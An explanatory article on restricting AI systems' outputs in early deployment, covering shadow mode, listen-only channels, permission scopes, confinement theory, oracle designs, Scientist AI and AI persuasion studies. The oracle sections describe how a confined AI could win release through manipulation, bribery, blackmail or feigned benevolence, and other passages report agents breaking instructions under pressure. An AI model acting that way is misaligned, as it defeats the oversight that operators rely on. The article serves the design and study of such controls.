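# Restricting an AI system's outputs during early deployment

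## What it means to restrict a new system's outputs

An output restriction is any limit that an operator sets on what an AI system may say, send or do. Operators rely on these limits most when a system is new, because real inputs differ from test inputs and nobody yet knows how well the system handles them. Hospitals, chatbot companies, AI laboratories and makers of self-driving software all restrict outputs in some way.

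A company could add an AI assistant to its internal chat and let it read every message but post none. Existing software comes close to this. OpenClaw is a program that connects language models to services such as Slack and Telegram. *Ambient room events*, a page of its documentation, describes an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or email) that follows a room in the background. What the agent writes about this background chatter reaches the room only if it calls a "message" tool. OpenClaw's ready-made set of coding tools omits that tool, so an agent with that set "will listen to room events and can never speak". The documentation presents this as a mistake to fix, but a cautious operator might want it.

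### From listening to speaking

The table runs from the tightest restriction to the loosest.

| Restriction | In the company chat | Who sees the output | What the output can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listen-only: the system can receive on a channel but not send on it | The assistant gets every message and has no means of posting | Nobody in the room, and perhaps nobody at all | Nothing in the room |
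| Silent phase: the operator records the outputs and nobody acts on them | The assistant's draft replies go to a log | The people who evaluate it | Only the later decision about its release |
| Propose-only: an action happens only if a person or another program carries it out | An employee reads each draft and posts it or drops it | The employee, then the room if the draft passes | The employee's judgement, and the room after approval |
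| Limits on topic, length or rate | The assistant posts by itself, but only about IT problems, or only a few times an hour | Everyone in the room | Whatever readers do about the permitted messages |
| Full output without tools | The assistant posts freely but cannot open files, send email or edit calendars | Everyone in the room | What readers believe and do, but no file or system directly |

An assistant can be listen-only and in a silent phase at the same time, because listen-only describes a channel and a silent phase describes what people do with the outputs. A rate limit bounds how far a bad run can go without restricting content. 0xranx's *Group Chat*, the documentation of another chat agent, describes a default cap of ten consecutive bot replies.

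The order in the table holds for a single channel. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys agents that listen to people's conversations and help in the background. In the design it proposes, users never see the agent's text directly, but the agent can call functions, some of which change the user's environment. An assistant that cannot post in the chat could still do damage by editing the shared calendar.

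### Preventing harm and gathering evidence

An operator may restrict outputs to prevent harm now, or to gather evidence for deciding later whether to trust the system with more. People often treat these purposes as the same, but a restriction that serves one can be useless for the other.

The simplest restriction is to leave the system off, which harms nobody but produces no data. In *Shadow mode deployments*, the software blogger nlathia sorts new systems into off, on and shadow mode. Shadow mode is the term used in software and vehicles for a silent phase, in which the new system runs alongside the one in charge. His team ran text classifiers this way to test their decisions about when to send customers an automatic answer. They logged each decision without sending anything, and staff checked a sample. Within days they had figures for precision (the share of "send" decisions that were right)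 and recall (the share of cases deserving an answer that the system identified).

The company's assistant can fail this second job while doing the first perfectly. When an OpenClaw agent writes text without calling the message tool, the program keeps the text private and logs metadata about the suppressed delivery. This protects the room, but the metadata provides little evidence about whether the reply was any good. If the operator removes the message tool, the model can't choose between speaking and staying quiet, so there is no record of that choice either. To get this evidence, the operator would have to supply a substitute tool that looks the same to the model but writes to a log.

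A rate limit, by contrast, lets some bad messages through, but it also lets the operator see how real colleagues react to them.

### Where the limit sits

The easiest way to restrict a model's outputs is to write the restriction into its instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces an instruction file that tells an agent in group chats to stay silent during casual banter, or when someone has already answered the question. This kind of restriction depends on the model following the instruction every time, however long the conversation gets.

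There is some evidence that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models rules that required some text and forbade other text, then led them through long debugging conversations. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. The decay is not universal, since Gemma 4 31B's compliance hardly fell. Repeating the rules restored compliance. All the rules concerned formatting. "Post nothing" is also a prohibition, but whether compliance with it would decay at the same speed is untested.

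*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) compared giving an agent a rule with withholding the tools it would need to break it. In 50 simulated airline tasks, the agent had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, and the simulated customers pushed back the first time it asked, with lines such as "just do it and stop asking". An agent with all its tools and the rule in its prompt broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with gpt-4.1. A version that received the booking tools only after a "yes" never broke it, but Sikaroudi points out that this result is weak evidence because the same keyword test determined both when the tools were released and what counted as a violation. The instruction's failures are more informative, and they appeared only when customers pushed back. With cooperative customers, the Haiku agent kept the rule in all 50 tasks. The study is small,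 has one author and covers one domain.

An instruction can also stop working even though the model still follows it. The file in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* includes an instruction to signal silence with a set code word. According to *Groups*, another page of OpenClaw's documentation, the program no longer treats that code word as a request for silence, and operators have to update old files. A model could follow an old file exactly without the program treating it as silent.

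A filter runs after the model and blocks some of its outputs, whether or not the model follows its instructions. Its weakness is that its test can be wrong. Sikaroudi's gate, which checked the customer's message for a "yes", would have accepted "yes, but not that one". A filter that scans the assistant's drafts for forbidden words will make similar mistakes.

Withholding the permission to post blocks a system's messages regardless of their content. Slack, the workplace chat service, gives apps separate permissions for reading and posting. Slack's *channels:history scope* lets an app view messages in the public channels it has joined, but posting requires another permission, chat:write, according to Slack's *Post messages in approved channels & conversations*. An app with only the reading permission isn't authorized to post, even if someone persuades the model to write a message.

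Removing an agent's permission to send messages doesn't always keep it silent. An OpenClaw agent without the message tool doesn't respond to background chatter. But if a colleague addresses it by name, OpenClaw treats the message as an ordinary request, finds no message tool, and falls back to posting the model's text automatically. Engineers say a restriction like this fails open, meaning that the output goes through when a part is missing. The panda, a device that links the driver-assistance software openpilot to a car, fails closed. According to the documentation of opendbc, its safety firmware, the panda starts up in a silent mode and sends nothing until someone selects another mode.

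The strictest restriction leaves a system with no working output channel. The electronic units in a car exchange messages over a shared pair of wires called a CAN bus, and a unit that receives a message correctly normally confirms it by putting an acknowledgement bit on the wires. According to Microchip's *Listen Only Mode*, a controller in that mode transmits no bits at all, including acknowledgements and error flags. Microchip's *Bus Monitoring Mode* describes one design in which the chip reroutes the acknowledgement internally, so that its own circuits register the bit but the bus never carries it. The chat bot told to keep quiet can still post, and the bot without permission can still compose a post for Slack to refuse, but the controller sends nothing that would need refusing. Its silence still depends on a register setting, though, and a program able to change that register could end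 it.

A unit in listen-only mode can still affect the bus by staying silent. If it is the only unit besides the sender, the sender gets no acknowledgement, signals an error and repeats its message over and over, as the controller manual section *Single-shot mode* describes. Listen-only mode leaves the traffic undisturbed only where at least two other units are already exchanging messages. A similar but smaller effect occurs in chat, where one OpenClaw setting makes the agent add an acknowledgement reaction to messages even in rooms where it is otherwise silent. The documentation advises a narrower setting for anyone who needs complete silence.

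All of this assumes that the operator runs the system. Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that developers can restrict a model far better when they host it themselves, because they can monitor its use and withdraw a capability later, and users have no copy to modify. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could generate no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

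### Systems that change while silent

An assistant that posts nothing may still be learning. A frozen system keeps the same model, instructions and memory throughout its silent phase, so every logged output is evidence about the same system. The OpenClaw agent, however, can update its memory while it listens. Even if the underlying model stays the same, by the time the company lets the assistant post, its memory includes a month of updates from office conversation, so the early logs describe a different system. An operator can deal with this by freezing the memory as well, or by taking a snapshot and giving later evidence more weight. Silence may also only postpone a disclosure, because the assistant can store something from a confidential exchange in week one and repeat it in a reply in week six.

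### When a forecast changes its own outcome

The most fundamental problem with silent evidence is feedback from outputs, in which an output changes the events the system later sees or is judged on.

Suppose the assistant forecasts what percentage of the week's support tickets will still be open on Friday. If nobody sees the forecast, 60% stay open. If the assistant posts it, staff take fright and close more tickets, half a percentage point more for each point forecast. (The numbers are invented.) Write *ŷ* for the posted forecast and *y* for the outcome:

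*y* = 60 − *ŷ*/2

A forecast that 60% of tickets will stay open is exactly right in the silent phase, when the assistant doesn't post it. Once the assistant posts it, only 30% stay open, so the forecast is wrong by 30 points. A forecast of 40% is wrong by 20 points in the silent phase but exactly right once posted, because posting it lowers the share of tickets that stay open from 60% to 40%. Ranking the two forecasts by their accuracy in the silent phase therefore selects the one that is less accurate once posted.

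*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to economics. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events. A silent phase makes every prediction private. Grunberg and Modigliani also showed, as Herbert Simon did the same year, that if the outcome lies within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, there is always a public forecast that can come true. A prediction can also help make itself true, as when a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes a click more likely. In medicine, the purpose of a prediction is often to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a condition in order to prevent it, which can make a useful warning look like a false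 alarm.

Feedback also changes what an assistant learns once it posts its forecasts. An assistant that retrains each week without posting keeps getting outcomes of 60 and keeps forecasting 60. If it posts, its forecasts of 60, 30 and 45 are followed by outcomes of 30, 45 and 37.5, and later forecasts approach 40, halving the distance each week. If staff had reacted by more than one point per point forecast, the swings would have grown. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the general result, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. Under smoothness conditions on the loss (the measure of error that training minimises), retraining settles on one stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* bounds how far the data move when the model changes, *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves, and *β* bounds how fast its gradient changes with the data. A stable model is one that retraining on the data it helped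 to produce would leave unchanged, but it is not necessarily a good one.

### Duration, measures and release

Before the company switches its assistant on, someone has to decide how long the silence lasts, what to measure, and what lifts it.

How long the restriction should last depends on how many silent cases are needed, and that depends on how rare the feared failure is. A fixed end date is easier to set, but two quiet weeks contain few examples of anything rare. The mix of cases also matters, because if a fault like the one Gamage found sets in at turn 16, a log of five-turn exchanges will never show it.

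For an assistant that mainly has to decide when to speak, *When2Speak* (2026) separates two errors. The false interruption rate is the share of moments requiring silence in which the system would have spoken, and the missed intervention rate is the share of moments requiring a contribution in which it would have stayed silent. Either rate alone can mislead, because an assistant that never speaks has a false interruption rate of zero but a missed intervention rate of 100%.

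The log also has to capture each decision when it happens. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automated workflows on code, recommends storing the system's prediction at decision time and warns against reconstructing it from logs later. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in chat. The study asked 89 people in 35 group conversations where a helpful message should have gone, then gave the same messages to 15 models. When the models could see the whole transcript, they picked a turn that some participant considered ideal 57.8% of the time. When they had to decide live, message by message, that fell to 19.0%, and 46.4% of their placements came before any participant would have welcomed the message. People outside the conversations who decided live did somewhat better, at 23.7% and 39.7%. A company that tested its assistant on old transcripts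 instead of logging its live decisions would overestimate how well it times its messages.

If the restricted phase ends on a set date, the restriction lifts regardless of the results in the log. An operator can instead write down acceptable error rates beforehand and name the person who decides when to lift it. Under GitHub's guidance, a workflow starts with reports, then moves to proposed changes that people preview, then to trial changes on a disposable target if the operator needs to test the writes themselves, and only then to the live system. The chat assistant might next write drafts for an employee to approve, then post in one channel. The company can't learn from the silent log how colleagues will respond to the assistant's messages, so it has to find out while a looser restriction is still in place.

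## Early theories of a system that may only answer questions, 1973 to 2018

The theory of confined systems began with ordinary software. A firm that runs its accounts through an outside tax program doesn't want the program's owner to learn the figures. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to ensure that such a program passes information only to the customer who called it. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence for a complaint.

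Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are ones the program has to use, such as the bill for its services, whose amount could encode a message to the program's owner. Covert channels carry information although they weren't built to. One example is the load a program puts on a shared machine, which other programs can detect.

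Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would close these routes, but Lampson rejected this as impractical because it would rule out even ordinary requests to the operating system. He proposed listing the channels and blocking each one, but admitted that no rigorous method was likely to find them all in even a moderately complex system. So an operator who closes the intended channel can't assume that every channel is closed. OpenClaw's acknowledgement reactions are a harmless present-day example of a channel other than the intended one.

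Two of his remedies reappeared decades later in designs for AI. One is to prevent a confined program from keeping any memory between calls, because it could otherwise collect data in one call and release it in a later one. The other is to limit how much information a channel can carry instead of trying to close it. If the form of the program's bill were suitably restricted, the program's owner could learn only "a few bits or tens of bits" from it, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.

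Lampson's customer could safely read the program's answer, because the danger was in what information reached other people. An answer from a very capable AI system may itself be dangerous to the person who reads it.

### A box with no leaks

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered confinement for the "singularity", a hypothetical process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. In his ideal, which he called "leakproof", developers would create such systems inside a simulated world from which nothing gets out, watch how they behave, and only then decide whether to let them affect the real world.

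Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof box is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them in some way. Even watching it lets information out of the box. If the watcher can also open the box, a system that understands human psychology could behave in whatever way gets the box opened, without any conversation. Chalmers concluded that developers would also have to restrict what goes in, and keep information about people away from the system.

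He thought that confining a superintelligence would almost certainly fail, but that confinement could still be useful for earlier and weaker systems. People could first observe a system without giving it control over anything, then loosen the limits in stages, allowing a little communication first and access to the physical world much later. This is close to the general case for restricting outputs during early deployment, which is most convincing for systems that can't yet outwit the people watching them.

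### The oracle

Designers who must allow an AI system some output can still restrict its form. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the oracle, an AI system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. A superintelligent system would have the power to steer the future by its goals, which might be flawed, and getting the goals right in general had proved harder than expected. An oracle seems to need less of that work because people decide whether to act on its answers, as they do with a propose-only agent. Even so, the paper reports "considerable challenges" in this narrow approach.

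The central weakness of an answer-only system is that its answers affect the people who read them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume perfect confinement in Lampson's sense, so the oracle can influence the world only through its answers. Drawing on the 2012 paper, they point out that it might still obtain its release through manipulation, feigned benevolence, bribery or blackmail, or through answers whose effects on the world eventually lead to its release. They also mention role-plays in which a person playing the oracle persuaded another person to let it out surprisingly often. These are thin evidence because they were informal and both players were human.

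Nobody knows how persuasive a future system could be, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case. In their model, the oracle picks one output from a set. Most outputs bring an ordinary reward, but at least one, which they call *e*, leads to the oracle's release and brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that can find *e* will always choose it. Their low-bandwidth oracle removes *e* from the set, while their counterfactual oracle keeps *e* in the set but makes it worthless to the oracle.

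### Picking from a fixed list

A low-bandwidth oracle may only pick from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

A choice among *n* equally likely answers carries log₂ *n* bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten answers. A page of 500 words has about 3,000 characters. Because English is predictable, a common estimate is roughly one bit per character, which gives the page about 3,000 bits, some 900 times as much. For safety, the number of possible messages matters more. An operator can think through ten answers in advance, but nobody can check every message that 3,000 bits can encode, because the number of such messages has more than 900 digits.

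Designers who want more general answers could estimate the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and permit anything shorter. This is a weaker safeguard than reading every entry on a list, because it fails if the estimate is too high. Neither method protects against unintentional errors. If a doctor asks whether a patient can safely go home, a wrong one-bit answer of "yes" may be fatal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the reward with a list of companies and the question of which one's shares will do best over the next week. If *r*(*o*) is the place in the week's ranking of the company that the oracle named, the reward is:

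*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

With ten companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the third-best earns 7/9 and the worst earns 0.

The limit weakens with repeated use, since about 900 such answers carry as much information as the page. The design therefore requires an episodic reward, meaning that the oracle maximizes only its score on the current question. If it tried to maximize its score on later questions too, it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Splitting a question between two oracles creates the same problem. If the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, two oracles could supply 5 bits each. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the operators can verify the first half, reward it and shut that oracle down before they ask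 for the second.

People read and act on a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so feedback from outputs remains a problem. Suppose that company A would do best if the oracle said nothing. If investors ignore the oracle, A is still the right answer. If they rush to buy whatever it names, and the named company always comes first, all ten answers earn the full reward and the oracle picks the winner instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" when this can't happen. Formally, with ∅ standing for a blank answer:

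arg max E[*R*(*o′*) | *o* = ∅] = arg max E[*R*(*o′*)]

The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed blank, and the right side is the answer that scores best when the oracle gives it. An operator needs an independent reason to believe the two agree, and such a reason is easier to find for tomorrow's weather than for share prices.

Some answers have no obvious score even after the outcome is known. If the oracle recommends one research project from a list and the operator funds only that one, the operator has no other result to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two results.

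### Answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle can write at any length. Its safety comes from the timing of its reward.

The oracle answers a question, and a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that. Occasionally the answer is sealed, so that nobody ever reads it. (Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.) An automatic system then waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and pays the reward. Written out:

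*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 if the answer is sealed and 0 if it isn't, *F* is the quantity that the question asks about, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)², the negative squared error.

With that rule, let *p* be the probability of sealing, and let *m* and *V* be the mean and variance of *F* in sealed rounds. The expected reward is then:

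−*p* × [*V* + (*m* − *o*)²]

Nobody reads a sealed answer, so neither *m* nor *V* can depend on it. The oracle can change only the (*m* − *o*)² term, and it does best by setting *o* equal to *m*, which means reporting what would happen if nobody read the report. The probability *p* changes the size of the expected reward but not the best answer, so a designer can choose to seal very few rounds.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to forecasts. When people read the forecast, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise earn plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise earn 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle announces 6. If the oracle announces 10.5, the company earns 10.5, so that forecast is self-fulfilling.

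Suppose an operator asks 10,000 questions about companies like this one and seals 1% of the answers, or about 100. People read the other 9,900.

| Answer given every time | Profit when sealed | Profit when read | Total score from the 100 sealed rounds | Total score if only the 9,900 read rounds counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 0 | −32,076 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | −2,025 | 0 |

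An oracle scored on the answers that people read would announce 10.5, inflating both the forecast and the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle would lose 2,025 points by announcing 10.5 and none by announcing 6. It also gains nothing from an answer designed to get itself released, because its reward is zero in the 9,900 rounds when people read the answer, whatever they do, and nobody reads the answer in the other 100.

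*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the world in which the answer goes unread, so the system has no incentive to influence the actual world, where people read it.

In the company experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly in sealed rounds, where nobody read its forecasts. Its error on the forecasts that people read never fell to zero, for the same reason that an accurate silent forecast of support tickets became inaccurate once it was posted. The network learned only from sealed rounds, so at a sealing rate of 1%, it takes about 50,000 questions to collect 500 rounds to learn from.

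### Assumptions and objections

The proof about the oracle's incentive holds only under several conditions. The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate. The oracle must shut down before anyone reads its answer, and it must not care about anything after the episode ends. It must also have no influence over the draw, because it prefers that its forecast be read. Under the squared-error rule, it loses points for every imperfect forecast that is sealed but none for one that is read.

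Operators also have to behave consistently. If the answer to an important question were sealed, they would be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because a first oracle that foresees the second question will forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so an oracle's answer could again influence the events being forecast.

The question must also have an outcome that a machine can measure. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment in the sealed rounds. Hospitals use a similar method in silent trials, which also compare predictions with outcomes that the predictions couldn't have influenced.

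*Contest*, a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, describes drawbacks of both designs. Users can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify terms. A counterfactual oracle's answer might not even mean anything to them, because it describes a world they don't live in.

This objection has less force for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prompt someone to act and so prevent the predicted harm. A counterfactual oracle gives such predictions, since it describes what will happen if nobody hears its answer. But the sealed rounds then become hard to accept. If the 10,000 questions ask which bridges are about to fail, nobody sees 100 of the answers, and the scorer waits to see whether those bridges fall. The paper also offers a variant that seals answers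 only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Users then receive every real answer, though its accuracy presumably depends on how well the system can model a world without that answer.

How much safety the design provides is also disputed. One commenter in the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* credits it with the insight that a system can learn while treating its own answers as unread. The commenter doubts, however, that the design prevents all manipulative behaviour or that adding it to another design would make that design safer.

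For today's models, the most important assumption is that the oracle maximises the reward its designers wrote down. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and testing but not in deployment. A model trained on sealed rounds might give accurate forecasts because it had learned a different goal that accuracy happened to serve. The mathematics can show which answers earn the most reward, but not which goal a trained network has learned. A fixed list doesn't have this weakness, because it restricts the system's outputs whatever its goal.

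### How much text alone can do

These safeguards are needed only if a system without tools can do harm through text alone, and the best recent evidence suggests it can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human persuader.

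The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

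The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a fundraiser from a firm that had collected money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

One condition comes close to a test of limited bandwidth. The AI models normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the models' influence fell, as the low-bandwidth argument predicts, and they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37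 to 12.

Messages became about 80% shorter, but their persuasive effect fell by only about 30%, or 4.2 points from nearly 14. A 55-word message still carries around 330 bits by the rough measure above, a hundred times as much as a choice among ten options. A company that limits its chat assistant to short, slow messages makes it about as persuasive as a champion debater, which is still far from harmless. The experiments didn't test any limit as narrow as a fixed list of answers.

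The evidence for Chalmers's other precaution, keeping information about people away from the system, is uncertain. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. One found messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, while another found only small effects from personalisation. The paper also describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. If persuasion depends mostly on facts, a system can persuade readers without knowing much about them.

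These results don't show that an oracle could persuade people to release it. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments measured ability, not whether a model would try it unasked. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine, and they had no particular reason to be on guard. Giving away some pence is also a much smaller step than releasing a confined system against an employer's orders. In the three attitude experiments, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later, and the effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

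Fading offers limited reassurance, however, when the feared decision has to happen only once. Participants could also hardly tell when they were being misled. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. A reviewer who can't independently check an oracle's answers may have the same difficulty.

### Scientist AI

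The best-developed recent version of the oracle is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in the same 2025 paper. It would combine a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It is meant to understand things without pursuing goals.

Bengio and colleagues address two old worries about oracles. An oracle that maximised the long-run accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. Even an honest oracle could in effect choose among futures if several predictions would each come true once announced. They address the first worry with a training objective that is fixed in advance and computed on a static dataset, so that no answer the system gives in the real world can improve its score. They address the second by letting users ask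 for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything else. This is the question put to the counterfactual oracle, without the sealed rounds. The system also keeps no lasting internal record of its dealings with the world, much like Lampson's program without a memory.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The guardrail is stricter when the estimate is uncertain. With a threshold of 1%, for example, it might block an action with an estimated risk of 0.8% if the plausible range ran up to 3%. The agent's operator needs only one bit of output, "allow" or "block", but that bit takes effect without anyone reading it first.

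Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the system for a plan of action may bring back some agency, and with it the risks of a system that pursues goals, even without any formal reward. The system's probabilities would also be approximate, because calculating them exactly would take far too much computing power. Their paper offers a research plan and verbal arguments for it, but the safety claims have not been tested on a working system.

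A Scientist AI would also stay restricted permanently, as Bengio and colleagues plan no later release like the one that follows a silent phase. If it performed well, it would answer more questions and take a larger role in checking other systems, but it would never become an agent. They hope it will help researchers build still more capable AI safely, and people would have to decide separately what those later systems may do.

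## Shadow mode in software and vehicles, from the 2010s

A Scientist AI would stay restricted permanently, but engineers who run a system in shadow mode usually hope it will take over from the older program or human driver now doing the job.

### Copying live traffic

A bank might use shadow mode to test a replacement for the model that approves or declines card payments. When a payment request arrives, the bank's software sends a copy to the new model. The old model decides as usual, and the shop receives that decision. The new model's decision goes only into a log, with the old model's decision, the time and the inputs. Analysts later compare the two models' decisions, investigate the differences, and recommend deploying, changing or dropping the new model.

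Suppose the log covers 10,000 payments (the numbers are invented):

| | New model approves | New model declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model approves | 9,700 payments, which went through | 120 payments, which went through |
| Old model declines | 60 payments, which never happened | 120 payments, which never happened |

The bank can score the new model on the 120 payments that only the new model would have declined, because they went through and customers will report most of the fraudulent ones within weeks. It can't do this for the 60 payments that only the new model would have approved, because the old model stopped them and nobody will report them as fraud. Some of those 60 came from honest customers at a till, and approving such payments may be the bank's main reason for wanting a new model. To judge them, the bank has to call the customers or review the cases by hand.

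Engineers can test a new system on old data instead of running it in shadow mode. According to nlathia, teams that worry about a new system often do this, or work through what-if scenarios on paper. His team's text classifiers were trained on old conversations whose labels were sometimes wrong, so the team couldn't tell from that data how well the classifiers would handle recent conversations.

The silent copy must not slow down the live system. If the old model answers in 40 milliseconds and the new one takes 300, software that waits for both makes every customer wait 300 milliseconds. Engineers can send the old model's answer first and let the new model finish afterwards, but the new model may then look up the customer's balance after the payment has changed it, and so use information the old model didn't have. Engineers can prevent this by saving the looked-up values with the request and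 giving both models the same ones. The log should also record how long the new model took, because in the live phase a correct decision that arrives too late is a failure. Even a copy that runs later puts load on shared machines and databases, so a cautious bank might start by copying one request in ten.

The log creates its own privacy risk. It stores customers' purchases in a second place, and analysts read records they would otherwise never see. If an outside company hosts the new model, the bank also discloses every copied request to that company. Lampson worried about this kind of leak, and discarding the model's answers doesn't prevent it. The bank can log only a sample, strip out names and card numbers, restrict who reads the log, and delete it after a few weeks. But if it strips out too much, the analysts can't tell why a payment looked suspicious.

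A new system in shadow mode can still change things even if engineers discard its answer. Before it reaches a decision, a payment program may freeze a card, send a text message or update a record. To prevent this, engineers can give the system read-only credentials and replace each function that makes changes with a stand-in that logs the attempt and returns a plausible reply.

Some of a shadow model's writes to shared data are easy to overlook. Suppose the live and shadow models share a counter of attempts on each card in the past hour, and each adds one per payment. Every payment then counts twice, so a rule meant to block a card at the fifth attempt blocks it at the third. The shadow model thus causes honest customers' cards to be blocked, even though nobody acts on its decisions.

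Companies usually run an A/B test to find out how customers respond to the new decisions, sending some customers to the new system and the rest to the old one and comparing what they do. Before testing whether automatic answers led customers to solve problems themselves, nlathia's team used shadow mode to check whether the classifiers picked the right answers. He adds that a live test can be hard to justify where cases are few and mistakes expensive, as in fraud monitoring, and he imagines that regulation may be an obstacle in credit scoring.

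### Shadow mode in cars

In a car, the existing system is usually a human driver. The silent software receives the sensor data and plans how to steer and brake, but it has no control over the car. Wachenfeld and Winner proposed running driving automation silently in ordinary traffic, a scheme called "virtual assessment of automation in field operation". In *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (2022), Wang, Storms and Winner later proposed a safety validation method within this scheme.

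Tesla brought shadow mode to wide public attention in October 2016. The company said it would build self-driving technology into every new car (Chapman, 2016). The software would run in shadow mode so that Tesla could learn which crashes the software would have prevented or caused. Regulators and the public would decide when it could actually drive (Malay Mail, 2016).

The same cars also had a simpler restriction. The Drive reported that Tesla would at first limit some driver-assistance features for calibration, including automatic emergency braking and lane holding, and enable them later by remote update. The drawback was that the first owners had to wait for full use of emergency braking, which exists to prevent crashes.

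Engineers can fairly easily count the accidents that software in shadow mode would have prevented if it had been controlling the car. Suppose a driver hits a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second, and the software had logged a command for full braking two seconds before the impact, when the car was 40 metres away. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

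Accidents that the software would have caused are much harder to count. If it plans a needless swerve, the human driver carries on and nothing happens. The log contains the planned path and a safe drive, so someone has to work out what the car would have hit and whether other drivers would have got out of the way. A tally that includes the accidents the software would have prevented but misses most of those it would have caused will make the software look safer than it is.

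Carmakers can collect shadow-mode data on a large scale because customers do the driving. If 100,000 cars each cover 30 miles a day, the software runs silently for 3 million miles in real traffic every day.

### What a log without failures can prove

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails in any one case. If the cases are independent, the probability of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean log becomes. At the usual 95% confidence level, an analyst with a clean log rules out every value of *p* that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest value left solves:

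(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

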